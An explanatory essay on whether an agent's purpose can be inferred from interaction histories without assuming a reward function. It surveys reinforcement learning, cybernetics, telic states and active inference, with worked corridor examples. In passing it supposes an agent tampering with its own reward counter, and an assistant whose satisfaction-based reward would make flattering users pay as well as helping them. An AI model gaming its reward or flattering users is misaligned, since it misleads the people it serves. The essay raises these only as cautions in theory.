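# Reward or Behaviour First: Can Purpose Be Recovered from Interaction Histories Without a Reward Function?

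## What reward, behaviour and purpose mean in this question

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting, observing the result and adjusting. Its designer usually specifies a reward, which assigns a number to each step of experience, and the program searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. Engineers have used this method to train programs that play chess and Go, control robots and reason about mathematics. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the same formalism to model how animals learn. All of these uses start with a reward and derive purposeful behaviour from it.

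A person watching a cat stalk a mouse sees only movements and their results, not a reward, yet can easily say what the cat is after. The question is whether a theory of purpose can start from a record of such movements and results without assuming a reward function behind it. Reward-first theorists doubt that it should. Many of them accept the reward hypothesis, the computer scientist Richard Sutton's claim that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising expected cumulative reward. "Behaviour-first" covers accounts that try to derive purpose from interaction, though not all their authors use the term. Inverse reinforcement learning connects the two approaches by inferring a reward from observed behaviour.

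### The loop and its record

An agent is whatever chooses the actions, and the environment is everything outside it. The environment produces an observation, the agent responds with an action, the environment produces another observation, and so on. The resulting sequence is a history:

o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition, which contains no rewards. The more usual record includes them. For example, *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a survey of the field, writes each step as a state, an action, a reward and the next state. This difference matters because much of the dispute is about whether rewards belong in the data at all or whether a theorist adds them afterwards.

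An agent is in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. At each step it observes which cell it is in and then moves left, stays or moves right. Walls block both ends, so an agent that tries to move right in cell 5 remains in cell 5. Someone has recorded a large number of histories. One begins in cell 2 and runs 2, right, 3, right, 4, right, 5, stay, 5, stay, and so on. In all of them, wherever the agent starts, it walks to cell 5 and stays there.

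A policy gives the probability of each action after each history. Often a shorter summary, called the state, contains everything in the history that matters for what happens next, and the policy can then depend on the state alone. In the corridor, the cell number can serve as the state. The policy in the records is "right" in cells 1 to 4 and "stay" in cell 5.

Policy and environment together determine how probable each history is. If e gives the probability of the next observation and π the probability of the next action, then

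P(o₁, a₁, …, oₙ, aₙ) = ∏ᵢ e(oᵢ | o₁, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁) · π(aᵢ | o₁, a₁, …, oᵢ).

These probabilities make up the history distribution. The corridor involves no chance, so for a given starting cell one history has probability 1 and all the others have probability 0. If the floor were slippery and each attempted move had a one in ten chance of failing, the same policy could produce many different histories. Walking from cell 2 to cell 5 without a failure takes three moves, so that history would have probability 0.9³, or 0.729.

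### Reward, return and value

A reward function assigns a number to each step. The corridor records contain no such numbers, so a theorist has to propose a reward function. The obvious one assigns 1 to each step spent in cell 5 and 0 to every other step. This is a Markov reward, meaning it depends only on the latest step.

The return is the sum of rewards from some time onwards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

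Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁

The value of a state s under a policy π is the return one can expect from there:

Vπ(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, π]

The return at one step includes the discounted return from the next, so the value of a cell equals the reward for being there plus γ times the expected value of the next cell. This is the Bellman equation. An agent in cell 5 of the corridor collects a reward of 1 and stays there, so with γ = 0.9, V(5) = 1 + 0.9 × V(5), which gives V(5) = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Working backwards from cell 5 gives the other values.

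| Cell | Recorded action | Reward now + 0.9 × value of next cell | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | stay | 1 + 0.9 × 10 | 10 |
| 4 | right | 0 + 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| 3 | right | 0 + 0.9 × 9 | 8.1 |
| 2 | right | 0 + 0.9 × 8.1 | 7.29 |
| 1 | right | 0 + 0.9 × 7.29 | 6.561 |

The recorded behaviour maximises expected return under this reward, because deviating for one step does not increase the return in any cell. For example, waiting one step in cell 4 before moving on yields 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 instead of 9, and stepping out of cell 5 and coming straight back yields 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 instead of 10. However, pushing right against the wall in cell 5 is worth exactly as much as staying, so the reward does not explain why the agent always stays.

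Even on the reward-first view, the goal "get to cell 5 soon" depends on the discount γ as well as the reward function, and the designer chooses both. Murphy gives the discount two roles: it keeps an endless sum finite, and it puts more weight on rewards that come soon. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. An agent in cell 5 can then expect ten steps there before the interaction ends, which is the 10 in the table. With γ = 1, the return would be infinite from every cell, so an agent that waited a thousand steps before moving would score no worse than one that went straight to cell 5. With γ = 0, only the present step would count, so an agent in cell 4 would have no reason to move.

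### Purpose before reward

Theories of purposeful machines are older than reinforcement learning, and an early and influential one did not use reward. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) sets out to study living things and machines by the same method, examining only an object's inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device for forecasting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The essay helped to found cybernetics, a study of complex systems that was most prominent in the two decades after the war.

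Rosenblueth and colleagues define behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the entity itself supplies the energy, and active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the entity reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in this sense. A roulette wheel has no purpose because its makers designed it to be random. A clock's maker had a purpose and its motion is orderly, but the clock itself has no purpose because it does not move towards a final condition.

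They had in mind negative feedback, in which an object's remaining distance from the goal controls what it does next. In the corridor, the error is 5 minus the current cell. The agent moves right while the error is positive and stays when it reaches zero. It doesn't add anything up over time or maximise anything. They accepted that some purposeful acts are not corrected along the way. A snake's strike at a frog, for example, is too fast for visual feedback to alter it. They reserved "teleological" for behaviour under continuing feedback.

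Two agents can choose their moves differently and still leave identical histories. Suppose one agent checks its cell at every step, while the other looks once at the start, works out how many moves it needs and counts them off. Someone has to interfere to tell them apart. If both start in cell 2 and an experimenter pushes each back one cell after its first move, the agent that checks will still reach cell 5, but the agent that counts will stop in cell 4.

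The weak point of the definition is the phrase "may be interpreted". The essay concedes that the definition is vague and defends the concept of purpose by appeal to voluntary action, in which a person who decides to drink from a glass selects the purpose and not a sequence of muscle contractions. That may well be true, but the person knows it through introspection, which is unavailable to a study restricted to inputs and outputs. The error signal raises a similar difficulty, because someone has to name cell 5 as the goal before "5 minus the current cell" counts as an error. The essay drew criticism in the journal that published it, and Rosenblueth and Wiener returned to the subject in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950).

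Scalar reward, a single number to accumulate, has a different origin. The psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed in his law of effect (1911) that animals tend to repeat responses that are followed by satisfaction. Alan Turing described a "pleasure-pain system" for a learning machine in 1948. In the 1950s Bellman and others worked out how to choose actions that maximise or minimise a total over time. The physiologist Harry Klopf argued in the 1970s that researchers studying learning machines had lost sight of the drive to obtain some results and avoid others. Sutton and Andrew Barto took up that idea, and by the end of the 1980s it had merged with the mathematics of control to form modern reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learner needs only the reward number, not the target that the feedback theorists required, and any target is implicit in how someone set up the reward.

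### What a theory takes as given

A primitive is something a theory takes as given and uses to define the rest. The same item can be primitive in one theory and derived in another. In the standard reinforcement learning problem, the reward is primitive and defines the goal. In the goal-conditioned version that Murphy describes, the goal is primitive. Someone names a goal state, and the reward is 1 when the agent is in that state and 0 otherwise. The corridor reward fits both descriptions, which differ in whether they take the reward or the goal as given.

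Three candidates for the primitive matter here: reward, preferences over histories, and behaviour itself.

Starting from reward has a practical advantage because long-run values can be calculated from one-step quantities by simple arithmetic, as the table above illustrates. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, grant this advantage but argue that a reward, such as 7, has no meaning alone. Doubling the reward in the corridor doubles every value but leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Abel and Ho therefore compare reward to the syntax of a language, and say that its semantics, or what it refers to, is a preference ordering over policies. They leave open whether a theory of goals should begin with the notation or with the meaning.

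Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over histories, or over distributions of histories where chance is involved. They define a goal as a ranking in which one course of experience is at least as good as another. The ranking makes no reference to the environment. An agent could prefer histories that end in a cell 6, although the corridor has none, and the environment would then limit which of the preferred histories it can bring about. The agent must still work out which actions lead to the histories it prefers.

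The simplest option is to take behaviour itself as primitive and say that the purpose is the policy, or a set of acceptable policies. Bowling and colleagues object that this leaves almost nothing to compute. If the purpose in the corridor is the rule "right in cells 1 to 4, stay in cell 5", then achieving the purpose means executing the rule, and intelligence surely involves more than that. The objection counts against a theory that equates purpose with one fixed policy in one setting, but it is weaker against the 1943 account, which tied purpose to the correction of errors and so covers what happens after a push. Habits are a further problem, because an agent that walks right out of habit and an agent that wants to be in cell 5 can leave exactly the same records. Abel and Ho distinguish goals from habits by asking whether behaviour changes when knowledge of the world changes, as when a rat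 stops going to a place that no longer has water.

### Three things "recover" can mean

People who disagree about whether purpose can be recovered without reward are often talking about different things. One is producing purposeful behaviour in an agent that receives no reward. Another is describing the purpose in recorded behaviour. The most ambitious is developing a theory of what makes something a purpose at all, without assuming a reward.

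A programmer can easily produce behaviour without reward by typing in the corridor policy by hand, and the agent will walk to cell 5. *Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"* (Yang, 2026) describes a more serious case, called prescriptive policy learning. The designer teaches the agent principles of behaviour, such as how to keep its balance or land smoothly, and uses chosen quantities and reference values to measure at every step how closely the agent follows them. The agents learned good policies without reward, outperformed reward-based methods with far fewer samples, and kept performing well in harder settings. The method clearly succeeds at producing behaviour, but it does not explain where purpose comes from, because the designer supplied the direction by choosing the principles and reference values.

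Describing is difficult for a different reason, because several descriptions can fit the same behaviour. The corridor agent may be seeking cell 5, or the right-hand wall, or the greatest possible distance from cell 1. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) studies a richer version of the problem. A reward machine is a small diagram of nodes and transitions that lets the reward depend on what happened earlier, so it can express "fetch the key, then open the door". The task is to find a machine that makes an observed policy optimal when both the rewards and the nodes are hidden. More than one machine can do this, so the problem is ill-posed. The paper therefore groups machines that have the same optimal policies and calls the one with the fewest nodes minimal. This is a sensible way to choose a description, but having fewer nodes is no evidence that the agent contains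 this machine rather than a larger equivalent, or that it contains any machine at all.

An explanation of purpose has to distinguish cases that a description can treat alike. A marble on a tilted floor also rolls from cell 2 to cell 5 and stays there, and "seeks cell 5" describes its path accurately. A theory of purpose should explain why the phrase is apt for the agent but only a figure of speech for the marble. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) aim at a kind of explanation. They object that standard models fix both the reward and the description of states in advance, from an outside observer's viewpoint. They propose that both emerge from the agent's goal, which they define as a preference over distributions of experience. If the proposal works, this preference replaces reward as the primitive, and one would still have to ask why the corridor agent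 prefers histories that end in cell 5.

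## The case for starting from reward

The reward hypothesis, whose 2004 wording Taha quotes in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single received number, the reward. One genuine purpose that no reward can express would therefore refute it. Because the reward is a single number, an agent that wants both to reach cell 5 and to save energy needs a rate of exchange between the two. Because the agent maximises an expected sum, a certain reward of 5 is worth as much as an even chance of 10 or nothing. The agent receives the reward and does not choose it. Bowling and colleagues read "received" in two ways. Either the agent can compute the number from its own observations, or a designer supplies it from outside.

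Sutton claims only that purposes can be "well thought of" as maximising cumulative reward, so a cat stalking a mouse need not add up reward internally. This makes the reward hypothesis easier to defend but weaker as an explanation, because an accurate description of a purpose may leave out what produced it. Bowling and colleagues later proved which preferences a Markov reward can express. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the hypothesis among three implicit assumptions that researchers should rethink, but still supports reinforcement learning as a framework for the science of intelligent agents.

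Much of the hypothesis's importance comes from John McCarthy's definition of intelligence, in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling and colleagues argue that if he is right, and if all goals amount to maximising reward, then whoever solves reinforcement learning has solved artificial intelligence. They add that reinforcement learning may even be necessary for this, since a system that could achieve every kind of goal would at least implicitly maximise reward.

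McCarthy's definition also lies behind their objection that a purpose defined as a policy leaves little to compute. Suppose someone rewires the corridor so that "right" moves the agent left and "left" moves it right. If the purpose is the recorded policy, an agent that starts in cell 2 fulfils its purpose perfectly even though it ends up pushing against the left-hand wall. If the purpose is to collect 1 for each step in cell 5, the agent has to discover that the controls have changed and work out a new policy. The example favours any account that fixes the goal before the environment, which includes a ranking of histories as well as a reward for what the agent observes.

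### One reward, many abilities

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), with Sutton among them, make a bolder claim. They propose that perception, memory, language and the other abilities we associate with intelligence arise in the service of maximising reward, because a rich environment requires them. They distinguish this claim about what happens to an agent that pursues a goal from Sutton's hypothesis about what goals are.

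"Reward is Enough" gives the example of an agent that receives +1 each time it collects a round pebble. To collect a modest number, the agent only has to recognise pebbles and pick them up. To collect more, it has to find pebble beaches and understand how tides move the pebbles. It might eventually persuade people to help, quarry stone and shape its own pebbles, or start a company. The reward specifies none of these skills, but the agent needs them to collect more pebbles in a world that contains tides, quarries and people.

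A squirrel that minimises hunger needs perception to identify good nuts, memory to find the ones it buried, and some social skill to mislead thieves. Silver and colleagues think that deriving these abilities from one objective explains more than giving each ability its own. A theory that treats vision as accurate labelling can describe how an animal tells crocodiles from logs, but not why it needs to. A single objective also explains how the abilities fit together.

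Their best evidence is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go from a reward of 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and struggled to combine them. AlphaZero learned them together and discovered new openings. The same algorithm learned different skills when DeepMind applied it to chess. This is good evidence that a sparse reward can organise complex behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about squirrels, because the rules of Go are fixed and known. Sutton similarly said in a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, that programs can plan in games because people already know how the moves work, but that the field still lacks agents that learn a model of their world and then plan with it. Javed, his co-founder at a new company, said more specifically that the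 field lacks agents whose models are built on abstractions they discover for themselves.

Any behaviour is optimal under some reward, so a critic could call the thesis trivial. If the corridor agent receives a reward of 1 for every step that matches the records and 0 for every other step, the recorded behaviour is optimal by construction. Silver and colleagues accept this but make a much stronger claim, that the abilities arise from rewards nobody chose in order to produce them. This claim depends on the agent having no easier way to get the reward. A pebble collector that could tamper with its own counter would not need to understand tides. Silver and colleagues also do not guarantee how fast an agent will learn, and they grant that one can construct environments in which learning fails.

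"Reward is enough" also argues that the choice of reward may matter surprisingly little. A squirrel that maximised its survival time or its number of offspring would need much the same perception and dexterity as one that minimised hunger. If so, many different rewards could lead to intelligence, but seeing a squirrel remember, climb and bluff would reveal little about which of them drives it. To find out, an observer has to look for situations in which these rewards favour different actions.

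Silver and colleagues think records of behaviour have another limit. A large collection of squirrel histories is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester, so an agent that only imitates squirrels will probably never build one. An agent that worked out what the squirrels were trying to get might do better, which is part of the appeal of inverse reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues also doubt that prediction could replace reward, because knowing what will happen next is not enough to decide what to do.

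### Goals and mere behaviour

Sutton pressed this last point in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025). An agent that keeps learning throughout its life needs some way to tell whether it has just done the right thing. Without a goal, no action is right, and the system is, in Sutton's words, "just a behaving system". Prior knowledge does not help, because it can hint at the right action only if there is one. Reward provides the missing definition, since the right action is the one that leads to more reward.

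Patel objected that large language models have the goal of predicting the next piece of text. Sutton replied that this is not a substantive goal, because the predictions do not influence the text that arrives. He was more willing to say that a model searching for a mathematical proof has one.

Sutton's argument shows that an agent needs a standard of better and worse, but not that the standard has to be a number the agent receives and adds up. A ranking of histories also makes some actions better than others. Sutton needs the reward hypothesis as a further premise to get from "goal" to "reward". He also leaves a lot of learning outside reward. An agent learns what follows from its actions by acting and watching, and it can correct its mistakes from what it observes, whether or not any reward is involved.

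Reward does have a practical advantage over a bare ranking, which is that it lets an agent learn before the outcome is known. A chess player may receive nothing until the game ends, and then has to work out which of its many moves deserve the credit. Temporal difference learning, a method that Sutton helped to develop, uses the value function to assign credit along the way. After each step the agent computes

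δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where s is the old state and s′ the new one. If δ is positive, the agent becomes more likely to repeat the action. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the player's value function rises from 0.5 to 0.7 when it captures a piece. With γ = 1 and no reward yet, δ = 0 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the capture is reinforcing long before checkmate. Sutton told Patel that someone who spends ten years building a company learns from intermediate progress in the same way.

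In 2016 Sutton had described goals rather differently. According to Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, he asked whether a thermostat is trying to achieve anything, and borrowed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's answer that a system has a goal when an observer finds it useful to understand its behaviour that way. This is close to Rosenblueth and colleagues' phrase "may be interpreted". It also gives behaviour some priority, since behaviour is what the observer is trying to understand. The two views are compatible if reward defines what a goal is and behaviour is the evidence that a system has one. But then whether a system has a goal depends partly on what the observer finds useful, so there is no sharp line between systems with goals and systems that merely behave.

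In Sutton's recent work, the agent itself invents many of the purposes visible in its behaviour. In a lecture at MIT, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he said that an intelligent agent has to be able to tell itself that it is doing well. He then described OaK ("options and knowledge"), a design in which the agent sets itself sub-problems in pursuit of reward. Each feature that the agent constructs from its experience gives rise to a sub-problem. The agent solves it by learning an option, which is a policy with a rule for when to stop, and then learns what tends to follow when it uses that option.

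Sutton illustrated this with a video of a baby moving from toy to toy and trying to make a sound happen again. An observer could correctly say the baby wants to hear the sound, even if the sound matters only as part of learning what toys can do. A short history may therefore reveal a sub-goal but little about the reward behind it. OaK remains largely a plan. Sutton said he could not yet show large-scale examples, mainly because it is still hard to train neural networks continually without them forgetting what they knew or losing the capacity to learn.

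In June, Sutton applied the same reasoning to creativity. In a speech covered by The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he argued that discovery requires variation, evaluation and selective retention, and that ordinary generative models lack the evaluation. He credited systems that have a check on their results, such as AlphaProof in mathematics and Claude Code in programming, with true discovery. Evaluation here can be a valid proof or a successful program run as well as a high reward, so the argument again supports a standard of success more directly than it supports reward in particular.

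Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have since left Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab, as BetaKit reports in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. They want to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts. Silver has also founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue reinforcement learning.

### Rewards from the world

A chess program has an obvious reward, but an assistant that has to help many people with many different things does not. Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), propose to build the assistant's reward from measurements of what its actions bring about. They call such rewards "grounded", and the signals could include heart rate, exam results, carbon dioxide levels and the strength of a new material. A report from someone who ate a cake and found it tasty also measures a consequence, whereas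 an expert's rating of the recipe before anyone has baked it is a forecast. Silver and Sutton argue that relying on experts' forecasts limits an agent, because it cannot discover a strategy whose merits the experts fail to see.

No single signal of this sort would make an assistant do what each user wants, so Silver and Sutton sketch a two-level scheme. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a number that serves as the reward. The agent learns to maximise this reward, while the user's feedback adjusts the network to select and combine signals better.

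Suppose a user wants to get fitter, and the reward for each day is the number of steps in thousands plus w times the hours of sleep. A hard plan produces 14,000 steps and 5 hours of sleep, while a gentle plan produces 9,000 steps and 8 hours. With w = 0, the hard plan scores 14 and the gentle one 9, so the agent recommends the hard plan. When the user complains of exhaustion, the network raises w to 2. The hard plan now scores 24 and the gentle one 25, so the agent recommends the gentle plan, although nobody told it which plan to choose.

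The network derives the reward that the agent maximises from day to day from a history of interaction, especially the user's responses, rather than taking it as given. This is closer to a behaviour-first account than the vocabulary suggests. Silver and Sutton offer an interpretation in which reward still comes first, because the user's feedback is the one overall reward and the network's output is an intrinsic reward that helps the agent earn it.

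That reading is right only if the goal is the user's satisfaction, in which case flattering the user would be as good as making them fitter, provided it satisfied them as much. If satisfaction is only evidence that the user is getting fitter, fitness is the goal and the feedback helps to estimate it. Silver and Sutton value the scheme partly because people could correct a bad reward as its effects appeared, for example before an agent that maximises paperclips used up the Earth's resources. They acknowledge that the scheme does not guarantee perfect alignment.

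### Where the reward comes from

When Patel asked what the reward of a general agent would be, Sutton answered, "The reward function is arbitrary." He said that it is winning for a chess program, may have to do with nuts for a squirrel, and is gaining pleasure and avoiding pain for animals in general. He would add a component for understanding one's environment better. This answer is useful in engineering because one learning method can then serve any goal. But it is incomplete as a theory of purpose, because even if a squirrel gathers nuts for their reward, we still need to explain why squirrels find nuts rewarding and not pebbles.

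Pleasure is not a reliable substitute for reward. In a report on a 2023 discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas, Taha describes pleasure and pain as biological signals of reward that sometimes diverge from it, as when an athlete puts up with painful training. People also cannot choose their motivations, so someone who enjoys pizza cannot simply decide to dislike it.

The obvious place to look for an origin is evolution. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto worked out this reply in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They distinguish fitness, which measures how well an agent's whole history turned out, from reward, which guides the agent while it learns. The best reward function r* is the one that leads a learner to the highest expected fitness:

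r* = argmaxᵣ E[F(h)]

Here h is the history that an agent produces while learning from reward r, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and the expectation averages over the environments the agent might face.

The best reward can differ from fitness. In one of the group's simulations, an agent gained fitness only from not being hungry, but it could not eat while thirsty. Agents did better if their reward function also rewarded relief from thirst. An agent rewarded only for not being hungry would have had to discover within its limited lifetime that drinking makes eating possible. Similarly, an animal can enjoy drinking for its own sake, although evolution favours drinking only because it helps the animal survive and reproduce. Silver and colleagues build on this work by suggesting that evolution explains the brain a baby starts with and that learning from an intrinsic reward explains how it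 becomes an adult brain.

This reply explains why animals have some rewards and not others without appealing to a designer, but it doesn't treat reward as fundamental. Fitness is a function of whole histories, so the theory starts with a ranking of histories and derives reward as an aid for learners with limited time and ability. Silver and colleagues would keep reward fundamental by treating reproductive success as one possible reward signal. That fits poorly with their own definition of reward as a number the agent observes at every step, since a squirrel, for example, never observes how many descendants it will leave.

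Bodily needs offer a more immediate explanation. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin set out in 2014, the body has set points for quantities such as temperature and water. The drive D measures how far the body is from its set points, and reward is the reduction in drive:

rₜ = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁

Suppose an animal's set point for water is 10 units and it drinks 3. If it had 4 units, it now has 7, so its distance from the set point falls from 6 to 3 and the reward is 3. If it had 9 units, it now has 12, so the distance grows from 1 to 2 and the reward is −1. The theory thus explains why the same drink is rewarding to a thirsty animal and unpleasant to one that has had enough. Adding up the discounted rewards gives

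G₀ = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The animal cannot change D₀, its present distance, so for any γ below 1 it maximises its return by keeping its future distances small, with the near future counting most. Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield defend a broader version of this idea in *Where Does Value Come From?* (2019), arguing that animals compare their current internal state with a desired one along several dimensions and try to reduce the difference.

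The reward therefore follows from the set point, much as the error signal in the corridor was 5 minus the current cell. This explains reward, because one can calculate how rewarding a drink will be from the state of the body. It doesn't explain the set points themselves, but evolution can account for many of them, since animals whose bodies maintained a fatal temperature left no descendants. It is less clear what set point would explain a mathematician's wish to prove a theorem. Positing a desired state in which the theorem is proved would only restate the wish.

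Both replies explain particular rewards by tracing them back to set points or directly to natural selection. The regress can stop at selection, because selection is not an agent and has no purpose that would need a further reward to explain it. But selection favours some histories over others without anyone receiving a reward for the outcome. A reward-first theorist can accept all this and still maintain that reward is the best way to express an agent's purposes once it has them, though it is harder to maintain that purpose begins with reward.

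## Purpose as a preference over whole experiences

If a ranking of histories can explain where rewards come from, a theorist can also leave out the reward and treat the ranking itself as the agent's purpose. Bowling and colleagues define goals this way, and two research programmes build theories of behaviour on similar definitions. The theory of telic states sorts distributions over histories by how well they serve a goal. In active inference, the agent has a target distribution and acts to bring its experience close to it. Neither theory needs a reward, but both have to explain where the preference comes from.

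### Telic states

In *States as goal-directed concepts*, Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024) start from Bowling and colleagues' definition of a goal and call a history an experience. Two distributions of experience are equivalent under a goal if each is at least as desirable as the other. A telic state, from the Greek *telos* (end or purpose), is a class of distributions equivalent in this sense.

The goal therefore determines which differences between experiences count as differences of state. In an example from Amir and colleagues, someone who only wants to reach the park can treat every route there as the same. If she also wants coffee on the way, she has to distinguish the routes that pass her favourite café from those that don't. Amir and colleagues trace the idea to Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who argued that people group objects under a concept because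 the objects serve the same purpose. Different objects are all "cups" to someone who wants to drink, for example.

Every policy produces a history distribution, so every policy belongs to some telic state, and learning means changing the policy until it belongs to a preferred one. To measure how far the agent still has to go, Amir, Niv and Langdon use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions:

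D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

It is zero if P and Q are identical, and it grows as Q gives less probability to outcomes that P makes likely. The telic distance R from a policy π to a telic state S is the smallest divergence between any distribution in S and the policy's own distribution Pπ:

R = min D(P‖Pπ), over all P in S

According to Sanov's theorem, the chance that N histories from the policy look like a sample from S shrinks roughly as e^(−NR), so the agent changes its policy in small steps that reduce R.

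Suppose the corridor agent's goal has two ranks. The agent prefers any distribution in which at least 90% of histories end in cell 5 to any in which fewer do. An agent that ends in cell 5 half the time has a telic distance of 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368. Once it gets there 80% of the time, the distance falls to 0.037. But for an agent that always stops in cell 3, the distance is infinite, which doesn't show what to change. That agent has to reach cell 5 by chance first, just as it would if it were learning from a reward for being there.

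Amir, Niv and Langdon also apply the method to a choice between two levers. If the goal is a certain number of wins, the best policy pulls the left lever with the same frequency as in the nearest desired distribution. They compare this to probability matching, people's tendency to spread their choices over two options instead of always taking the better one. But the resemblance depends on the goal. If the left lever wins 80% of the time and the right lever 20%, an agent that wants an average of five wins in ten will pull each lever half the time, while one that wants eight will pull only the left.

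Telic states require consistent preferences, because equivalence classes make no sense if A is as good as B, and B as good as C, but A is not as good as C. People's choices sometimes violate this. *States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2023), an earlier version of the work, argues that people judge distributions from random samples of experience, and that an unlucky sample can make a consistent preference look inconsistent. This is a plausible explanation for occasional lapses, but it would not explain someone who repeats the same cycle of choices every time.

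### Rats and sugar water

Amir and colleagues analysed rats' choices in an established laboratory task to show that one can infer such a goal from behaviour. A rat sniffed an odour at a central port and then poked its nose into one of two wells to get sugar water. One odour meant that the left well would give a reward, another meant the right, and a third meant that either would. In each block of trials, the reward on one side was larger or came sooner than the reward on the other, and the experimenters changed this arrangement between blocks without signalling it.

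The researchers looked for the goal that best fitted each rat, within a family of goals that score a history h by

g(h) = [β₁(big − small) + β₂(short − long) + β₃(right − left)] / length of h

The brackets contain counts of large and small drinks, short and long delays, and pokes to the right and left. The squares of the three weights must add up to 1, because otherwise making the weights larger would raise any positive score.

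For comparison, the researchers simulated animals that met the same odours and reward rules but chose sides at random. The goals fitted to the real rats put significantly more weight on large drinks and short delays than those fitted to the simulated animals, but the weight on side did not differ significantly. The real rats also scored higher on their fitted goals than the simulated animals did on theirs. The 2023 version also tested random weights in place of the fitted ones, and the rats' advantage disappeared.

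This is good evidence that the rats' choices brought them larger and earlier drinks than chance would have. It is weaker evidence about what they wanted, because the best-fitting weights are proportional to the average differences in each rat's own record. If those averages are 0.3 for amount, 0.4 for delay and 0 for side, the fitted weights are 0.6, 0.8 and 0. The method would assign a goal in the same way to an animal that got large drinks by accident, so the comparison with random choices is very important. The researchers also chose the three features in advance, knowing that animals in this task tend to favour large and early rewards.

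Every feature in the score is a count of single events, so an ordinary reward for each event would express the same goal. The rat analysis did not test the theory's more distinctive claim, which is about preferences for patterns, such as a musician's enjoyment of how movements and sounds fit together. The only finding that goes beyond the counts comes from one rat, whose reaction times were longer when its telic state was higher and did not correlate significantly with the trial number. The other rats would be worth checking for the same effect.

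### A target for experience

Active inference is a framework from neuroscience in which an agent's goal is a probability distribution over outcomes, and the agent acts to bring about those with high probability. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) describes preferred outcomes as prior beliefs that constrain planning. "Belief" is an odd word here, since a person lost in a desert prefers water without expecting to find any, so the theory needs a second distribution for what the agent predicts. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) specifies an agent by a prediction model and a preference model, both of which cover whole courses of events.

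In *Active inference*, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) treat reward as just another observation that an agent may or may not prefer, so how rewarding an outcome is depends on the agent, not its surroundings. They define the surprise of an outcome as −ln P(outcome), and hold that agents maintain themselves by staying in unsurprising states. An animal does this when it keeps its body temperature within a narrow range, so the homeostatic set point is a special case of a preferred distribution.

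An active inference agent chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy, G. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) divides it into three terms:

G = risk + ambiguity − novelty

Risk is the divergence between the outcomes the agent predicts under the plan and the outcomes it prefers. Ambiguity is how uncertain its observations would remain even if it knew the true state of the world. Novelty is how much it expects to learn about how the world works. Risk contains the agent's preferences, and the other two terms concern information.

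Suppose the corridor agent's preferred distribution for its final cell gives 0.9 to cell 5 and 0.025 to each of the other four. A policy that is certain to end in cell 5 has a risk of ln(1/0.9) = 0.105, and one that is certain to end in cell 3 has a risk of ln(1/0.025) = 3.69. If the other terms in G are equal and the agent chooses policies with probability proportional to e^(−G), it will choose the first policy 36 times as often as the second.

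Neither plan has the lowest possible risk. A policy that ended in cell 5 nine times in ten, and in each other cell one time in forty, would match the target exactly and have a risk of 0. An agent that maximised a reward for cell 5 would have no reason to end up anywhere else. Sajid and colleagues point out that matching a distribution is different from maximising a reward. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) covers a limiting case in which the difference disappears because the preferences put all their probability on the most rewarding observations. Whether the target is just a reward written differently therefore depends partly on how one sets it.

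Many versions of the theory score fixed sequences of actions, which is a serious limitation when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an agent in cell 2 of the slippery corridor, where one move in ten fails, wants to be in cell 4 after three steps. The best fixed sequence is two moves and a stay, in any order, and it succeeds with probability 0.9² = 0.81. An agent that can use the third step to make up for a slip succeeds with probability 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.9 = 0.972. For this reason, *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* argues that a planner must represent how its later actions would change with what it observes.

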